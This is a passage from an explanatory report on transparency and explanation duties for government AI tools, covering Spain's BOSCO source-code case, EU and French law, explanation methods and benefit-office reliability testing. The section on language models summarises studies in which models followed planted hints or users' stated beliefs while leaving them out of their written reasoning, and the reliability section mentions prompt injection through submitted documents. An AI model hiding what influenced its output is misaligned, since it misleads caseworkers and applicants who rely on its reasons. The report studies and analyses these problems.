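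Since February 2025, Australia has required each agency to publish an AI transparency statement, rather than a record for each tool. A year later, researchers led from the University of Sydney found that many agencies' statements were hard to find or not very informative, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). Even a good statement would tell a benefit claimant only how the agency approaches AI overall.

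| Instrument | What a reader can learn | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| UK transparency record | The purpose, data, technology and risks of one tool | Exempt details, and tools without a record |
| Dutch Algorithm Register | The purpose, legal basis and data of one tool | Tools that the public body has not entered |
| Australian transparency statement | An agency's general approach to AI | How any particular tool works |
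| Chinese algorithm filing | That a model or service exists, and who provides it | How a government office uses it |
| Notice or label | That AI took part in a procedure or produced a text | How well the tool performs |
| EU database of high-risk systems | The provider, the purpose and the public bodies that use the system | Entries on policing, migration and border control, which only authorities can see |
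| Source code | The program's exact instructions | Anything the program learned from data or fetches from elsewhere |

Providers do not have to enter benefits tools in the EU database until December 2027. None of the instruments in the table requires an agency to publish how often its officials catch its AI tool's errors, although that figure would help the public judge whether human review works.

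### The BOSCO case

Registers contain what agencies choose to write about their tools. A non-profit organisation in Spain took seven years to win the right to check such a description against the program itself.

The Spanish government gives vulnerable households a discount on their electricity bills. Since late 2017 a program called BOSCO has checked who qualifies. An applicant sends her form to her electricity supplier, which enters her details on a ministry platform. The program consults official records and reports that she qualifies, that she does not, or that it could not complete the check. The supplier must follow the result. BOSCO gives no reasons when it finds that she does not qualify.

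About 2.4 million people had received the discount under the earlier scheme. After everyone had to reapply, the number fell to about 1.5 million, although an estimated 4.5 million met the criteria, according to *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026), an article by the free-software campaign group FSFE. These figures do not measure BOSCO's errors, because the government had also tightened the rules and many eligible people may never have applied. But some rejected applicants contacted Civio, a Madrid non-profit that monitors public bodies. BOSCO had automatically rejected one of them, a widowed pensioner, although she was entitled to the discount whatever her income.

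Civio asked the energy ministry for the program's documents on 17 September 2018, according to the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the Supreme Court judgment that settled the case. Civio requested the technical specification, the test results, any other documents that explained how BOSCO worked, and the source code, which is the program's instructions as programmers write them. The ministry did not reply, which legally counted as a refusal. In February 2019 the Transparency Council, Spain's freedom-of-information authority, ordered the ministry to release everything except the code, which the council considered protected by intellectual property.

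The ministry handed over two documents. One described what BOSCO did and how, and the other listed typical applicants and how the program should respond to each. According to Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, Civio revealed in the same year that BOSCO was wrongly refusing people. Civio told the court that the program turned down widows and required large families to give a consent that the law did not require.

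Two courts still refused to order the release of the code. The first held in December 2021 that the two documents already showed how BOSCO worked. It added that a public body, not a program, made the decision and that applicants could appeal against it. The National Court agreed in April 2024, relying heavily on a government official's report about security. According to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024), the official warned that someone who knew the code could attack the ministry's systems, use them to mine cryptocurrency and access tax data.

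Civio argued in its appeal to the Supreme Court that even if some of the code was sensitive, the government had to release at least a partial version (Civio, *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake*, 2025). Civio later said it would settle for the part that makes the decision. By then the Transparency Council had changed its view on public algorithms, and it withdrew from the case instead of defending its ruling.

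On 11 September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over all the code. It treated software as public information, which the law allows the government to withhold only when doing so is justified and proportionate in the particular case. The National Court had accepted that disclosing the code carried risks but had not weighed them against the reasons for disclosing it.

The Tribunal Supremo considered those reasons unusually strong. The discount protects poor households, and BOSCO's refusals are automatic and unexplained. A programming error would therefore affect every similar applicant, and each would have trouble noticing it. Spain also had no independent authority to check such programs. The court found the ministry's functional description insufficient because only the code would allow an exact comparison between the program's instructions and the legal requirements.

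The government's lawyers had described BOSCO as merely auxiliary. The court accepted that the program was an instrument and not itself an administrative act or a regulation, so copyright could protect it. But it also found that BOSCO made the decision, since suppliers had to follow the result. The court then reasoned that if the program's function was as limited as the lawyers said, the security risk was limited too.

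Some Spanish administrative lawyers welcome the ruling but doubt that Civio needed the code. The rules on the discount leave no discretion, so a refused applicant can prove the error by showing that she meets them. These critics think it was worse that BOSCO gave no reasons and that no official checked its refusals. They are right about an applicant who knows the rules and complains, but their remedy does not help people who wrongly assume that the program was correct. Reading the code can show which groups the program excludes before anyone in them complains. Outsiders might find many of the same errors without the code if they could run invented applicants through BOSCO, but Civio had no such access.

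Civio won the case, but it was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025, according to its management report for that year. It made enforcing the ruling an aim for 2026.

The precedent is limited to Spain. A 2016 French law counts source code among the government documents that must be released in certain circumstances, though French courts have sometimes blocked access, according to FSFE. A Dutch court denied a volunteer access to the code of an app that streams parliamentary debates. That app does not decide anyone's entitlements, so the Spanish court's main reasons would hardly have applied to it.

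### Trade secrets, gaming and security

Governments that withhold details of their tools usually rely on one of three arguments. The strength of each argument depends a good deal on the tool and on which details the agency withholds.

The trade secrets argument against disclosure is that competitors could copy a product, which would discourage firms from developing it. This argument was weak in the BOSCO case because the state owned the program and had created it to carry out a public task, not to sell it. The Tribunal Supremo added that the government could reduce the risk of copying by setting conditions, such as a ban on sharing the code or a duty of confidentiality.

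A private provider has more to lose from disclosure. The housing office's supplier may sell the same fraud score to 40 other offices, and its method may account for most of the company's value. Giving an auditor or a court confidential access would address much of this concern. But the public still would not see the method, and a watchdog that has signed a confidentiality agreement may be unable to publish the code that proves an error.

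Italy's Council of State reasoned in its 2019 judgment 8472 that firms which supply tools for the exercise of public power accept the transparency that goes with it. This is fair to a provider that knew the terms when it signed, so an agency should write disclosure requirements into the contract. The agency has little leverage afterwards. Trade secrecy is also a poor reason to withhold error rates, since a competitor cannot rebuild a model from knowing that 12% of its fraud warnings were false.

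Gaming, where people who know how a tool works adapt their behaviour to get the result they want, is mostly not a problem for legal criteria. If the law sets an income limit of 1,800 a month, that limit is already public, and someone who qualifies because her income is lower has not cheated. An applicant could lie about her income, but she could do that without seeing the code, and the remedy is to check payslips.

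The concern is more serious for the fraud score. Suppose the model gives a higher score to applicants who changed their bank account in the last 60 days. If the office publishes this rule, a fraudster can wait until day 61, while an honest applicant who has just left her husband may have had to open a new account and would still get the higher score. The office therefore has a good reason not to publish the exact features and thresholds.

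An office that keeps the details of its score secret can still publish the kinds of data the score uses, how often its warnings prove wrong, and whether it flags some groups more than others. It can also send a random 5% of low-scoring files for a full check. People who have learned to keep their scores low would then still have a 1 in 20 chance of being checked, so the office would depend less on secrecy. If the score works only while its details are secret, the office should ask how long that will last, because former employees and repeat applicants will learn some of them anyway.

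In the BOSCO case, Spain's National Cryptologic Centre supported the security argument for withholding the code, concluding in a report that revealing any application's source code makes its vulnerabilities more severe. The court accepted this as a fact but noted that it applies to every application. If it were enough to justify a refusal, no government program's code could ever be released. The code contained no applicants' personal data, and the government had already published the code of its COVID-19 contact-tracing app, Radar COVID, despite the same inherent risk.

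The court also argued that independent readers can find weaknesses early and that an agency expecting readers will take more care. Neither advantage is guaranteed, because outsiders may never examine an obscure benefits program, while an attacker needs to find only one flaw. A more dependable approach is to publish the decision rules and withhold the sensitive parts. The lines of code that compare income with a limit reveal little of use to an attacker, unlike passwords, server settings and the connections to tax databases. Civio's fallback request for the decision-making part would have allowed roughly this division.

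### What the code reveals in different systems

A reader can determine from the source code of a rule-based program such as BOSCO whether the program follows the law. For example, she can check whether it tests income before granting the discount to pensioners who are entitled to it whatever their income. But she needs the version in use and any tables of limits that it reads from a separate file. Even correct code can wrongly refuse someone the discount if the tax office's record of their income is out of date.

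The public can sometimes identify a fault in a government system without seeing its code. A welfare lawyer could have spotted the problem with Robodebt from one accurate sentence in a public register about how it averaged people's incomes. A general description of BOSCO would not have revealed its error, because the statement that the program checked the legal requirements would have sounded right.

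Someone who obtained only the code for the housing office's fraud score would learn little about how it scores cases. The code of a trained model typically contains general instructions for learning from examples and calculating a result. This model differs from others in its parameters, the numbers it learned from old cases. Someone who also has the parameters can reproduce a score, but a large model may have millions of them, and she could not tell from reading them whether the score is fair.

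Judge Quintana, who drafted the BOSCO ruling, described "black box" systems in a 2026 paper as technically complex, opaque in content and restricted in access to their code. Opening access to the code would remove only the third obstacle. He also noted that machine learning draws statistical inferences from data, so a system can give wrong results while working normally. Someone checking the code for programming mistakes might therefore find none.

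For such a score, the provider's account of how it built and tested the model is usually more informative:

- which old cases it used, and whether "fraud" meant a court's finding or only an investigator's suspicion;
- which facts about applicants enter the score, and above what score the office investigates;
- how often the model wrongly flags honest applicants and misses fraudulent ones, overall and for different groups;
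- when the provider last tested it, and on whose applicants.

If investigators mostly checked foreign applicants in the past, they will have found more fraud among foreigners, and a model trained on their files, with fraud defined as what they found, may learn to flag foreigners. Neither the code nor a plain-language summary would reveal this, but an auditor who saw how the provider chose the training cases might well suspect it. She could then test the model on pairs of files that differ only in nationality.

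The tool that summarises files and drafts letters runs on a language model that the provider may rent from another company. The housing office then has neither the model's code nor its parameters. Even if it had both, nobody could tell by reading them whether the model would leave a hospital letter out of a summary. The public learns even less from a register entry stating that the office "uses a large language model to assist staff".

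The office can also disclose the model's name and exact version, with the dates of any changes, because the same file may produce a different summary after the provider replaces the model. It can publish the standing instructions that accompany every request. If they tell the model to "keep the summary under 150 words and focus on financial information", readers can see why a summary might omit a hospital letter. It can also list the sources the model searches, such as the policy manual and its date, since a model that consults an old manual will apply limits that may have since changed.

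Test results on the kind of files the office handles are the most useful information for the public. If staff compared 200 summaries with the original documents and found that 14 had omitted something relevant, the public would learn that the tool leaves out relevant material in about 7% of cases. The figure would apply only to the version of the tool and the instructions used in the test, so the office would have to repeat the test when either changed. Publishing the instructions slightly helps people who want to manipulate the model through the documents they submit, but the office could withhold the few lines that guard against this and publish the rest.

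### Whether disclosure changes anything

The Tribunal Supremo expected openness to strengthen people's trust in public administration, but it offered this as a principle, not a measured effect. More trust is also a doubtful goal, because someone who learns that BOSCO refused widows who were entitled to help ought to trust it less. Disclosure should lead people to trust good tools more than bad ones, which requires telling them how the tools perform. A record that describes only a tool's purpose and safeguards might reassure people about good and bad tools alike.

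The evidence that disclosure changes behaviour is somewhat better, though it comes from a few cases and not from controlled comparisons. The ministry released its two BOSCO documents in 2019, and Civio publicised the program's errors that year. The documents probably helped, although complaints from rejected applicants had already pointed to a problem. Civio had the skills to use the documents, but few of the people who had lost the discount could have done the same.

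Public bodies do not always comply with legal duties to disclose. Civio counted 324 transparency rulings that Spain's central government had not complied with between 2015 and March 2025, and another 942 at regional and local level. The Digital Freedom Fund, which supports litigation on digital rights, has since given Civio €25,000 to document how agencies resist the BOSCO precedent and to choose two or three cases for court, according to the fund's *Hidden automated decisions for social services*. The targets include algorithms in social security and public employment services.

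Researchers in Australia may soon be able to follow the effects of disclosure over time. ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* describes a project that saves successive versions of agencies' AI transparency statements and compares the wording. According to the project, a redesigned website can introduce false changes. Researchers could still use the comparisons to see whether agencies improved their statements after the critical findings of February 2026. They would need information from inside the agencies to learn whether the agencies also changed how they use AI.

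## Explaining a single decision

An applicant who has read in a public register that the housing office scores claims for fraud risk may still not know why the office refused hers. She needs an explanation of that decision, but people use "explanation" to mean at least three different things.

Suppose the office refuses a woman's claim because a rule-based program puts her income at 1,840 euros a month and the limit is 1,800. A causal account explains how the output arose. The program took a wage of 1,780 euros from her payslip, added a travel allowance of 60 and compared the total with the limit. The legal reasons that justify the decision are that the statute excludes people with more than 1,800 euros a month and that her payslip shows she has more. Advice would explain that her claim would have succeeded if her income had been 40 euros lower.

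These accounts can differ in how well they expose a mistake. If the statute does not count travel allowances as income, her income is 1,780 and she was entitled to the benefit. She can find the mistake from the causal account, but the legal reason makes it hard to notice because "your income is above the limit" sounds complete. The advice correctly predicts what the program would do, but it might lead her to cut her working hours to get a benefit she already had a right to.

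### The ordinary duty to give reasons

Administrative law mostly requires authorities to give legal reasons for their decisions. In *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, De Bellis compares how eleven legal systems would treat a hypothetical tax notice. The tax authority demands more tax and a penalty for fraud, and the only reason it gives is that it used an algorithm. The taxpayer's income and tax payments were the same as the year before.

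Courts in Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and probably the UK would overturn the notice for lack of reasons. Dutch courts expect the authority to disclose the assumptions and data behind its decision promptly and in full. English law has no general duty to give reasons, but the courts have developed a duty from the principle of fairness, and any reasons given must be "proper, adequate and intelligible". In Germany, Estonia and France, the outcome would depend on the evidence instead, and in China it could depend on either the reasons or the evidence.

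An authority that loses for lack of reasons may be able to write better ones, but one that loses for lack of evidence has to prove its case. A letter stating only "the tool gave you a fraud score of 80" should fail on both counts, because a score is not a ground for refusal in the housing statute and does not prove fraud.

However, the duty covers only the decision, so a letter that cites the income limit and the payslip could satisfy it without mentioning the program. The woman with the travel allowance would then have received reasons without learning what went wrong.

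### Dun & Bradstreet and the logic actually applied

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR comes closer to requiring a causal account, because it entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because her credit standing was too weak according to an automated assessment.

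The company behind the assessment told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed trade secrecy for the rest. The score it sent her indicated very good credit, although the actual profiling had evidently led to the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had to give her more information, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling.

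The Vienna court that heard her challenge appointed an expert, who listed what she should receive: her data, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The company would also have to supply scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

In February 2025 the EU court held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula alone nor a description of every step would be enough. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from giving an explanation. The company also had to explain why the actual result differed from the one it had sent her.

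A company that relies on trade secrets must still give the protected information to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. The Court therefore rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

Simplicity and accuracy conflict here. CK could have understood a two-sentence explanation but could hardly have checked it. With patience and some mathematics, she could have used the expert's list to check the calculation. The Court's solution depends a good deal on an authority or judge being willing to compare the simple explanation with the actual calculation.

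The ruling covers decisions under Article 22. These are solely automated decisions and, since SCHUFA, scores on which someone else's decision strongly depends. If the housing caseworker really weighs each file, the applicant probably cannot use the ruling to get an explanation of the fraud score.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act addresses this gap. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies when an agency takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system, so it can apply even when a caseworker is involved. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand that the agency clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

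A housing office, for instance, would have to tell a claimant that a fraud score led it to request more bank statements and that it refused the claim because two deposits remained unexplained. It might not have to tell her how the model arrived at the score, since the article puts the duty on the agency and the provider may be the only one who knows.

De Bellis thinks Article 86 would not apply to the tax notice, because the Act's list excludes systems that detect financial fraud. That exclusion is in the entry on credit scoring. Public benefits have a separate entry, so the housing office probably could not rely on the exclusion.

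The right in Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published a contribution arguing that the right's practical effect may be limited because it is secondary to the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems. This seems right for fully automated decisions. But when an official uses a tool and then follows or overrules it, the person affected may have a right to an explanation only under Article 86.

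Article 86 does not help anyone yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, it applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify benefits tools as high-risk start on 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides for national delegations, explained while the delay was still a proposal that the article may apply without practical effect, because no system yet counts as high-risk.

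### France: no explanation, no automated decision

French law lets an agency automate a decision only if it can explain that decision. In decision 2018-765 DC, the Constitutional Council reviewed a law that let agencies base individual decisions solely on an algorithm. The challengers argued that a self-learning algorithm could revise its own rules, so the agency would no longer know which rules it had applied.

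The Council upheld the law because of its safeguards. The decision must state that an algorithm produced it, and the person affected can ask for the algorithm's main characteristics. If she appeals within the administration, the agency must decide again without relying on the algorithm alone. The agency may not use sensitive data, such as health data, in such a decision. It must also master the system and its changes well enough to explain to her, "in detail and in an intelligible form", how it worked in her case.

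The Council drew two prohibitions from this. An agency may not use an algorithm as the sole basis of a decision if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without breaching a protected secret. It also may not do so if the algorithm can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation.

According to a text from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, a 2017 decree requires an agency to provide information including the data and their sources, the operations carried out, and the parameters "applied to the situation" of the person, with any weighting given to them. This resembles what the Austrian expert wanted for CK.

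De Bellis points out that French disclosure law has exceptions, including one for preventing offences, which would allow an agency to withhold the source code of a tax-fraud algorithm from the taxpayer. Under the Council's decision, however, an agency that keeps the working principles of its fraud score secret for this reason cannot use the score as the sole basis for a decision.

The housing office's scoring model was trained on old files and stays fixed until the provider retrains it, so the ban on self-revising algorithms may not apply to it. The duty to explain in detail is the bigger obstacle, because it could rule out even a fixed model if nobody can explain how it treated a particular applicant. But an agency can avoid both limits by adding a caseworker, as it can with Germany's section 35a.

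### Three methods on one claim

The natural way to explain a rule-based program's decision is to trace the rule, listing each condition in order with the applicant's data and the result. For instance, a wage of 1,780 plus a travel allowance of 60 makes 1,840, which is over the limit of 1,800, so the program refuses the application. Such a trace shows completely how the program reached its result, and it is short enough for a letter. It doesn't show whether the program's rule matches the law or whether the payslip was right. Robodebt's averaging, for example, could have produced an accurate trace for every unlawful debt.

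The fraud score has no chain of conditions to trace, but the office can show how much each factor contributed. In the simplest kind of model, the score is a starting value plus a fixed number of points for each factor present. Suppose an applicant's file gives the following, and the office orders an extra check at 70 points:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting value | 20 |
| Changed bank account in the last 60 days | +25 |
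| One payslip missing | +18 |
| Deposits differ from payslips | +22 |
| More than three years at the same address | −10 |
| **Score** | **75** |

In an additive model these contributions are exact. Without the new bank account the score would be 50, and the account changes the score by the same amount whatever the other entries are. The applicant would have learned none of this from "We gave your data equal weighting", the sort of information CK received.

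The table shows the applicant which suspicions she has to dispel, but not why a new account should count for 25 points. The provider's old fraud cases included many recent account changes, but she may have had an innocent reason for hers. The table also doesn't justify a refusal, because having a new account doesn't breach any condition of the benefit.

Many models are not additive. Suppose another model adds 40 points only if the applicant has both a new account and a missing payslip, and nothing for either alone. Removing either factor removes all 40 points, so each seems to have contributed 40, for a total of 80, even though the model added only 40.

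The Shapley value, a common solution, averages each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. If the new account comes first, it adds 0 and the missing payslip then adds 40; in the reverse order, the account adds 40. Each factor therefore gets an average of 20. The total is now right, but no step in calculating the score added 20 points. An applicant who read "missing payslip: 20 points" and sent the payslip would see her score fall by 40.

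A counterfactual explanation shows the applicant which change in the facts, such as an income 40 euros lower, would have changed the result. Producing one requires only the ability to rerun the model with altered data, not access to its internal workings. In CK's case, the Court of Justice accepted that, for profiling, such information could be sufficiently transparent and intelligible.

Most results have several counterfactuals, and somebody has to choose among them. The applicant with 75 points would have avoided the check if she had sent the missing payslip (57 points), had matching deposits (53) or kept her old bank account (50). The payslip is the most useful one to tell her about because she can still send it, but it isn't necessarily the most important fact about her score.

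The choice of counterfactual can also conceal a factor that the model used. If the model added another 8 points for a foreign passport, her score would be 83, and sending the payslip would still bring it below 70. The office could give her accurate, helpful advice without revealing that it scored her nationality. Counterfactuals are therefore a weak basis for challenging a decision, although they are often the best guide to the next application.

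### When a language model writes the reasons

The drafting tool in the housing office can produce a recommendation, a paragraph of reasons and a list of missing documents, which together look like all three kinds of explanation. But a language model generates its reasons in the same way as the rest of its text, with no guarantee that they are what produced the recommendation.

Many recent models write out their working before they answer, and researchers have tested whether this working is faithful, meaning that it mentions what influenced the answer. The usual test is counterfactual. Researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option when given the hint, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the working should mention it.

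In a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had followed only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026) set out to extend this work in *Lie to Me*, testing 12 models whose parameters are public on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 answers, and their written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models.

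The rates depend heavily on the measurement method. A different way of classifying the same answers gave 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8% in this test, almost double its earlier result, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Models mentioned the hint in 79.4% of cases when it was a leaked answer key, but in only 35.5% when it was a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

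The low figure is more worrying for an office, because benefit files contain many earlier decisions. If a model reads the first refusal before drafting a second, it may base the second on the first but cite only the payslips.

An applicant would normally see only the final letter, not the model's working. Young also searched the workings and final answers for telltale words and found that about 87.5% of workings mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers. For one model, the figures were 93% and zero. Young's conclusion that models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgement goes too far, because the prompt asked them to select one option and a short answer has little room to explain how it was reached. Even so, a short letter is incomplete if it leaves out something that influenced the decision.

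*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 models in December 2025 and found that they mentioned a planted hint in 20.7% of ordinary trials. This figure is not comparable with Young's because it includes trials in which the model ignored the hint, and an explanation can omit a hint that had no effect and still be faithful. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference.

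When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they answered yes in 99.4% of cases. Mehta takes this as evidence of deliberate omission. But the question was leading, and the hint was still in the conversation for the model to process again, so the answers are weak evidence of what happened the first time. A caseworker who asks the tool "did the fraud score influence you?" would have the same problem.

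Instructing the models beforehand to report any hints raised the reporting rate to 100%. However, the models also reported hints in 68.2% of control trials that contained none, and in a separate comparison the instruction cut accuracy by 15.9 percentage points. The false-report rate may be somewhat overstated, because Mehta searched for words such as "hint" and might have counted replies saying that there were no hints. Even so, an office could not fix the problem by adding "disclose everything that influenced you" to the tool's instructions.

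Models were especially likely to follow hints about what a user believed, doing so in 45.5% of trials. If a caseworker tells a model that she suspects fraud and asks for a draft, it may repeat her suspicion with supporting reasons, and she may mistake this for a second opinion.

These experiments used exam questions with planted hints, so the percentages do not carry over to benefit files, but the method does. Suppose the office runs a late application through the tool 20 times with the fraud score visible and gets 16 recommendations to refuse, then runs it 20 times without the score and gets 4. The score evidently matters, even if every draft cites only the hospital letter. Repeated runs are necessary because the same file can produce different drafts. The comparison gives a more trustworthy account of what caused the recommendation than anything the model writes about itself, though it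 shows only that the score matters, not how.

### Officials also write their reasons afterwards

Defenders of such tools rightly point out that officials don't record their thought processes either. A caseworker may form an impression in the first minute and write the reasons once she knows the outcome, or have a colleague draft them. This is legally acceptable because the test is whether the decision is justified, and a court can check the stated grounds against the statute and the file without knowing what she was thinking.

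The reply is persuasive when the official has weighed the case. Suppose she reads the hospital letter, concludes that it covers only two of the six weeks' delay, and decides to refuse. The tool then turns her conclusion into three clear paragraphs. How the model generated the wording hardly matters, because the reasons are hers. She can defend them, answer questions about them, and change her mind if the applicant produces a second letter.

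Even for human officials, the law considers the actual reasons for a decision as well as the written ones. An official who refuses a claim because of the applicant's nationality but writes that it was late has acted unlawfully, even if lateness would have justified the refusal. The applicant may find this difficult to prove, but the written reasons do not make the refusal lawful. For solely automated decisions, the Court of Justice expressly requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", which a plausible justification written afterwards would not provide.

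The reply fails when the caseworker signs the tool's draft without considering the file. The decision letter then states that the hospital letter does not excuse the delay, but she never formed that view, and the model's recommendation may have depended on the fraud score. Nobody decided for the reason given, yet a court that reads only the decision letter would find nothing wrong with it.

Issuing an AI-written decision without reading it is most serious where the official has discretion. If the law permits either accepting or refusing a late application, the same model could probably write an equally convincing letter for either outcome, so a convincing justification is no evidence that anybody chose between them. The damage is smaller where the law leaves no choice. If the applicant's income is above the limit, the payslip supports the refusal regardless of who wrote the justification,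 though the decision may still be invalid because the official did not read it.

Many real cases lie between these. The caseworker reads the draft, finds it reasonable and signs. She has adopted its reasons, but automation bias may have led her to check only the points it raised. If she had written down her own view before reading the draft, and the office had kept that note, it could tell her reasons from those in the draft.

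A fresh review can also supply a missing justification. In the Netherlands, a taxpayer must first ask the tax authority to reconsider, and the authority re-examines the decision and may correct its reasoning. The French rule that an agency may not rely only on the algorithm when it hears an appeal has a similar effect. In both countries the reasons come after the original decision, and the law accepts them because someone has to decide the case again. However, applicants who find the first letter convincing are unlikely to ask for a review.

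## Reliability and security

A housing office's decision letter can give clear, lawful reasons and still be wrong because an AI tool's summary left out a hospital letter. The office therefore needs to know how often the tool makes such errors and whether anyone could cause them on purpose.

A tool is reliable if it is right often enough for its task, for all groups of applicants, and stays that way as files, laws and software change. It is secure if it keeps working properly when someone tries to misuse it, for instance to change its output or access other people's data.

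A success rate that is high enough for reliability can be too low for security, because an attacker chooses what the tool sees and can try repeatedly. Suppose a filter stops 95% of documents that carry hidden instructions. A fraudster who submits 20 different versions has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through, if the attempts are independent.

### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Robustness means coping with errors and inconsistencies, such as a payslip in an unfamiliar format. The provider's instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metric used to measure it. The article also covers security threats, including tampering with training data and inputs designed to make a model err.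 It does not name prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text in its input as an instruction, but a document written to mislead the model fits the description of an input designed to make it err.

Under Article 26, the agency must monitor the system and suspend it if there is reason to think its use endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Both articles apply to benefits tools from December 2027.

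In China, the October 2025 guidelines from the Cyberspace Administration of China and National Development and Reform Commission require departments to monitor accuracy and security in real time, prepare emergency plans, and intercept prompt injection and attacks that exhaust a system's resources. The Internet Society of China's 2025 association standard is more detailed, requiring support for test sets drawn from government work, human evaluation and model version tracking. It also requires the model to decline questions outside its competence, but only recommends detecting manipulated inputs while the model is in use.

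None of these texts sets a minimum accuracy. This is reasonable, because a 5% error rate may be tolerable for sorting letters but unacceptable for stopping someone's rent support. But it leaves the agency to choose both the minimum and how accuracy is measured.

### When most warnings are false

Suppose the housing office receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are wrong. Its tool flags 160 of the wrong claims and 490 of the correct ones.

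| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Correct claims | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

The tool flags 80% of the wrong claims and only 5% of the correct ones. But correct claims are so much more common that only 160 of its 650 flags, about 25%, are right. A caseworker who treats a flag as evidence of fraud will be mistaken about three in four flagged applicants.

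The provider could truthfully declare an accuracy of 94.7%, since the tool classifies 9,470 of 10,000 claims correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would score 98%. Overall accuracy is therefore nearly useless for a task like this, and an agency should ask for the false positive and false negative rates separately.

The tool is still useful for choosing which files to check. It finds 160 wrong claims in 650 flagged files, while the office would have to check about 8,000 randomly chosen files to find as many. A flag is therefore a good reason to look at a payslip, but it doesn't justify refusing a claim, since most flagged claims are correct.

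The share of flags that are correct also depends on how many of the claims being checked are wrong. With the same error rates, a tool would be correct in 94% of its flags if half the claims in the provider's test set were wrong, but in only about 7% in an office where 50 of 10,000 claims are wrong. The housing office may therefore learn very little from a figure measured at another agency or on a test set that the provider filled with fraud cases.

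Averages can also hide differences between groups of applicants. Suppose citizens made 8,000 of the 9,800 correct claims and foreign nationals made the other 1,800. If the tool wrongly flagged 280 of the citizens' claims and 210 of the foreign nationals' claims, the total would still be 490 and the overall false-flag rate 5%, but the rate would be 3.5% for citizens and 11.7% for foreign nationals.

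### Testing before launch, and afterwards

The office needs a local test set to get its own figures. It can build one from closed files with agreed outcomes, as it does when testing caseworkers. It should keep these files from the provider, which could otherwise tune the tool to them. It should also include more unusual files than a random sample would contain, such as those of self-employed applicants or people with two landlords, and then weight the results to match the real caseload.

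Testing the tool on small groups requires enough files from each group. If the tool makes no mistakes in 30 files from refugees, its true error rate for refugees could still be around 10%. If it makes no mistakes in 300, the rate is probably below 1%.

The test set will usually reveal kinds of file that the tool handles badly. The office can exclude these from the tool's use, for example by sending handwritten statements and documents in certain languages straight to a caseworker. The software should enforce these exclusions, because a busy caseworker may not remember that the tool is unreliable for one employer's wage slips.

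A test on old files cannot show how the tool fits into the work. The next step is to run it alongside existing practice, at first without showing caseworkers its output, and compare the results. The office can then let some randomly chosen caseworkers use it while others work as before. The choice should be random because volunteers may already be faster or more careful than their colleagues.

A tool's reliability can decline after launch even if nobody changes it, for example when a large employer redesigns its payslips or Parliament raises the income limit. The test set also needs to be rerun for each new version of the language model, because a new version can perform better on average but worse on one kind of file.

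The office should decide before launch what result would make it switch the tool off. For example, staff could compare 200 randomly chosen summaries with the original files each month, and the office would stop using the tool if more than 10 contained an error or omission that could change the decision. If the true rate of such errors were 10%, each monthly check would have about a 99% chance of stopping the tool. At a true rate of 2%, the chance would be less than 1%. Without such a rule, managers who have already cut staff because of the tool will be tempted to explain away bad results.

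### The Home Office's asylum summaries

Few governments publish error rates for the language models they use on real cases. The British Home Office is a partial exception. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more, for the officials who decide the claims.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot of an AI tool in two units between May and October 2024. In the first phase, 60 decision-makers used the tool and 15 worked without it; in the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Decision-makers with the tool took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review transcripts, and a sample of their decisions passed quality review about as often as decisions made without it.

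That last result is weaker than it looks, because technical specialists read every summary before the decision-makers did and removed the 9% they found inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore does not show how the decision-makers would have handled those summaries.

Other findings come from small samples. In the survey, 23% of users, apparently six of 26 respondents, were not fully confident in the summaries. The pilot was too small to test fully whether outcomes differed between groups. The designers left transcript references out of the summaries to keep the pilot simple, so an official who doubted a sentence had to search for its source.

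A minister told Parliament in a written answer that the tool went live on 27 April 2026, and stressed that officials must read all the evidence before deciding (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). The feedback and evaluation arrangements were still "being set out" that day.

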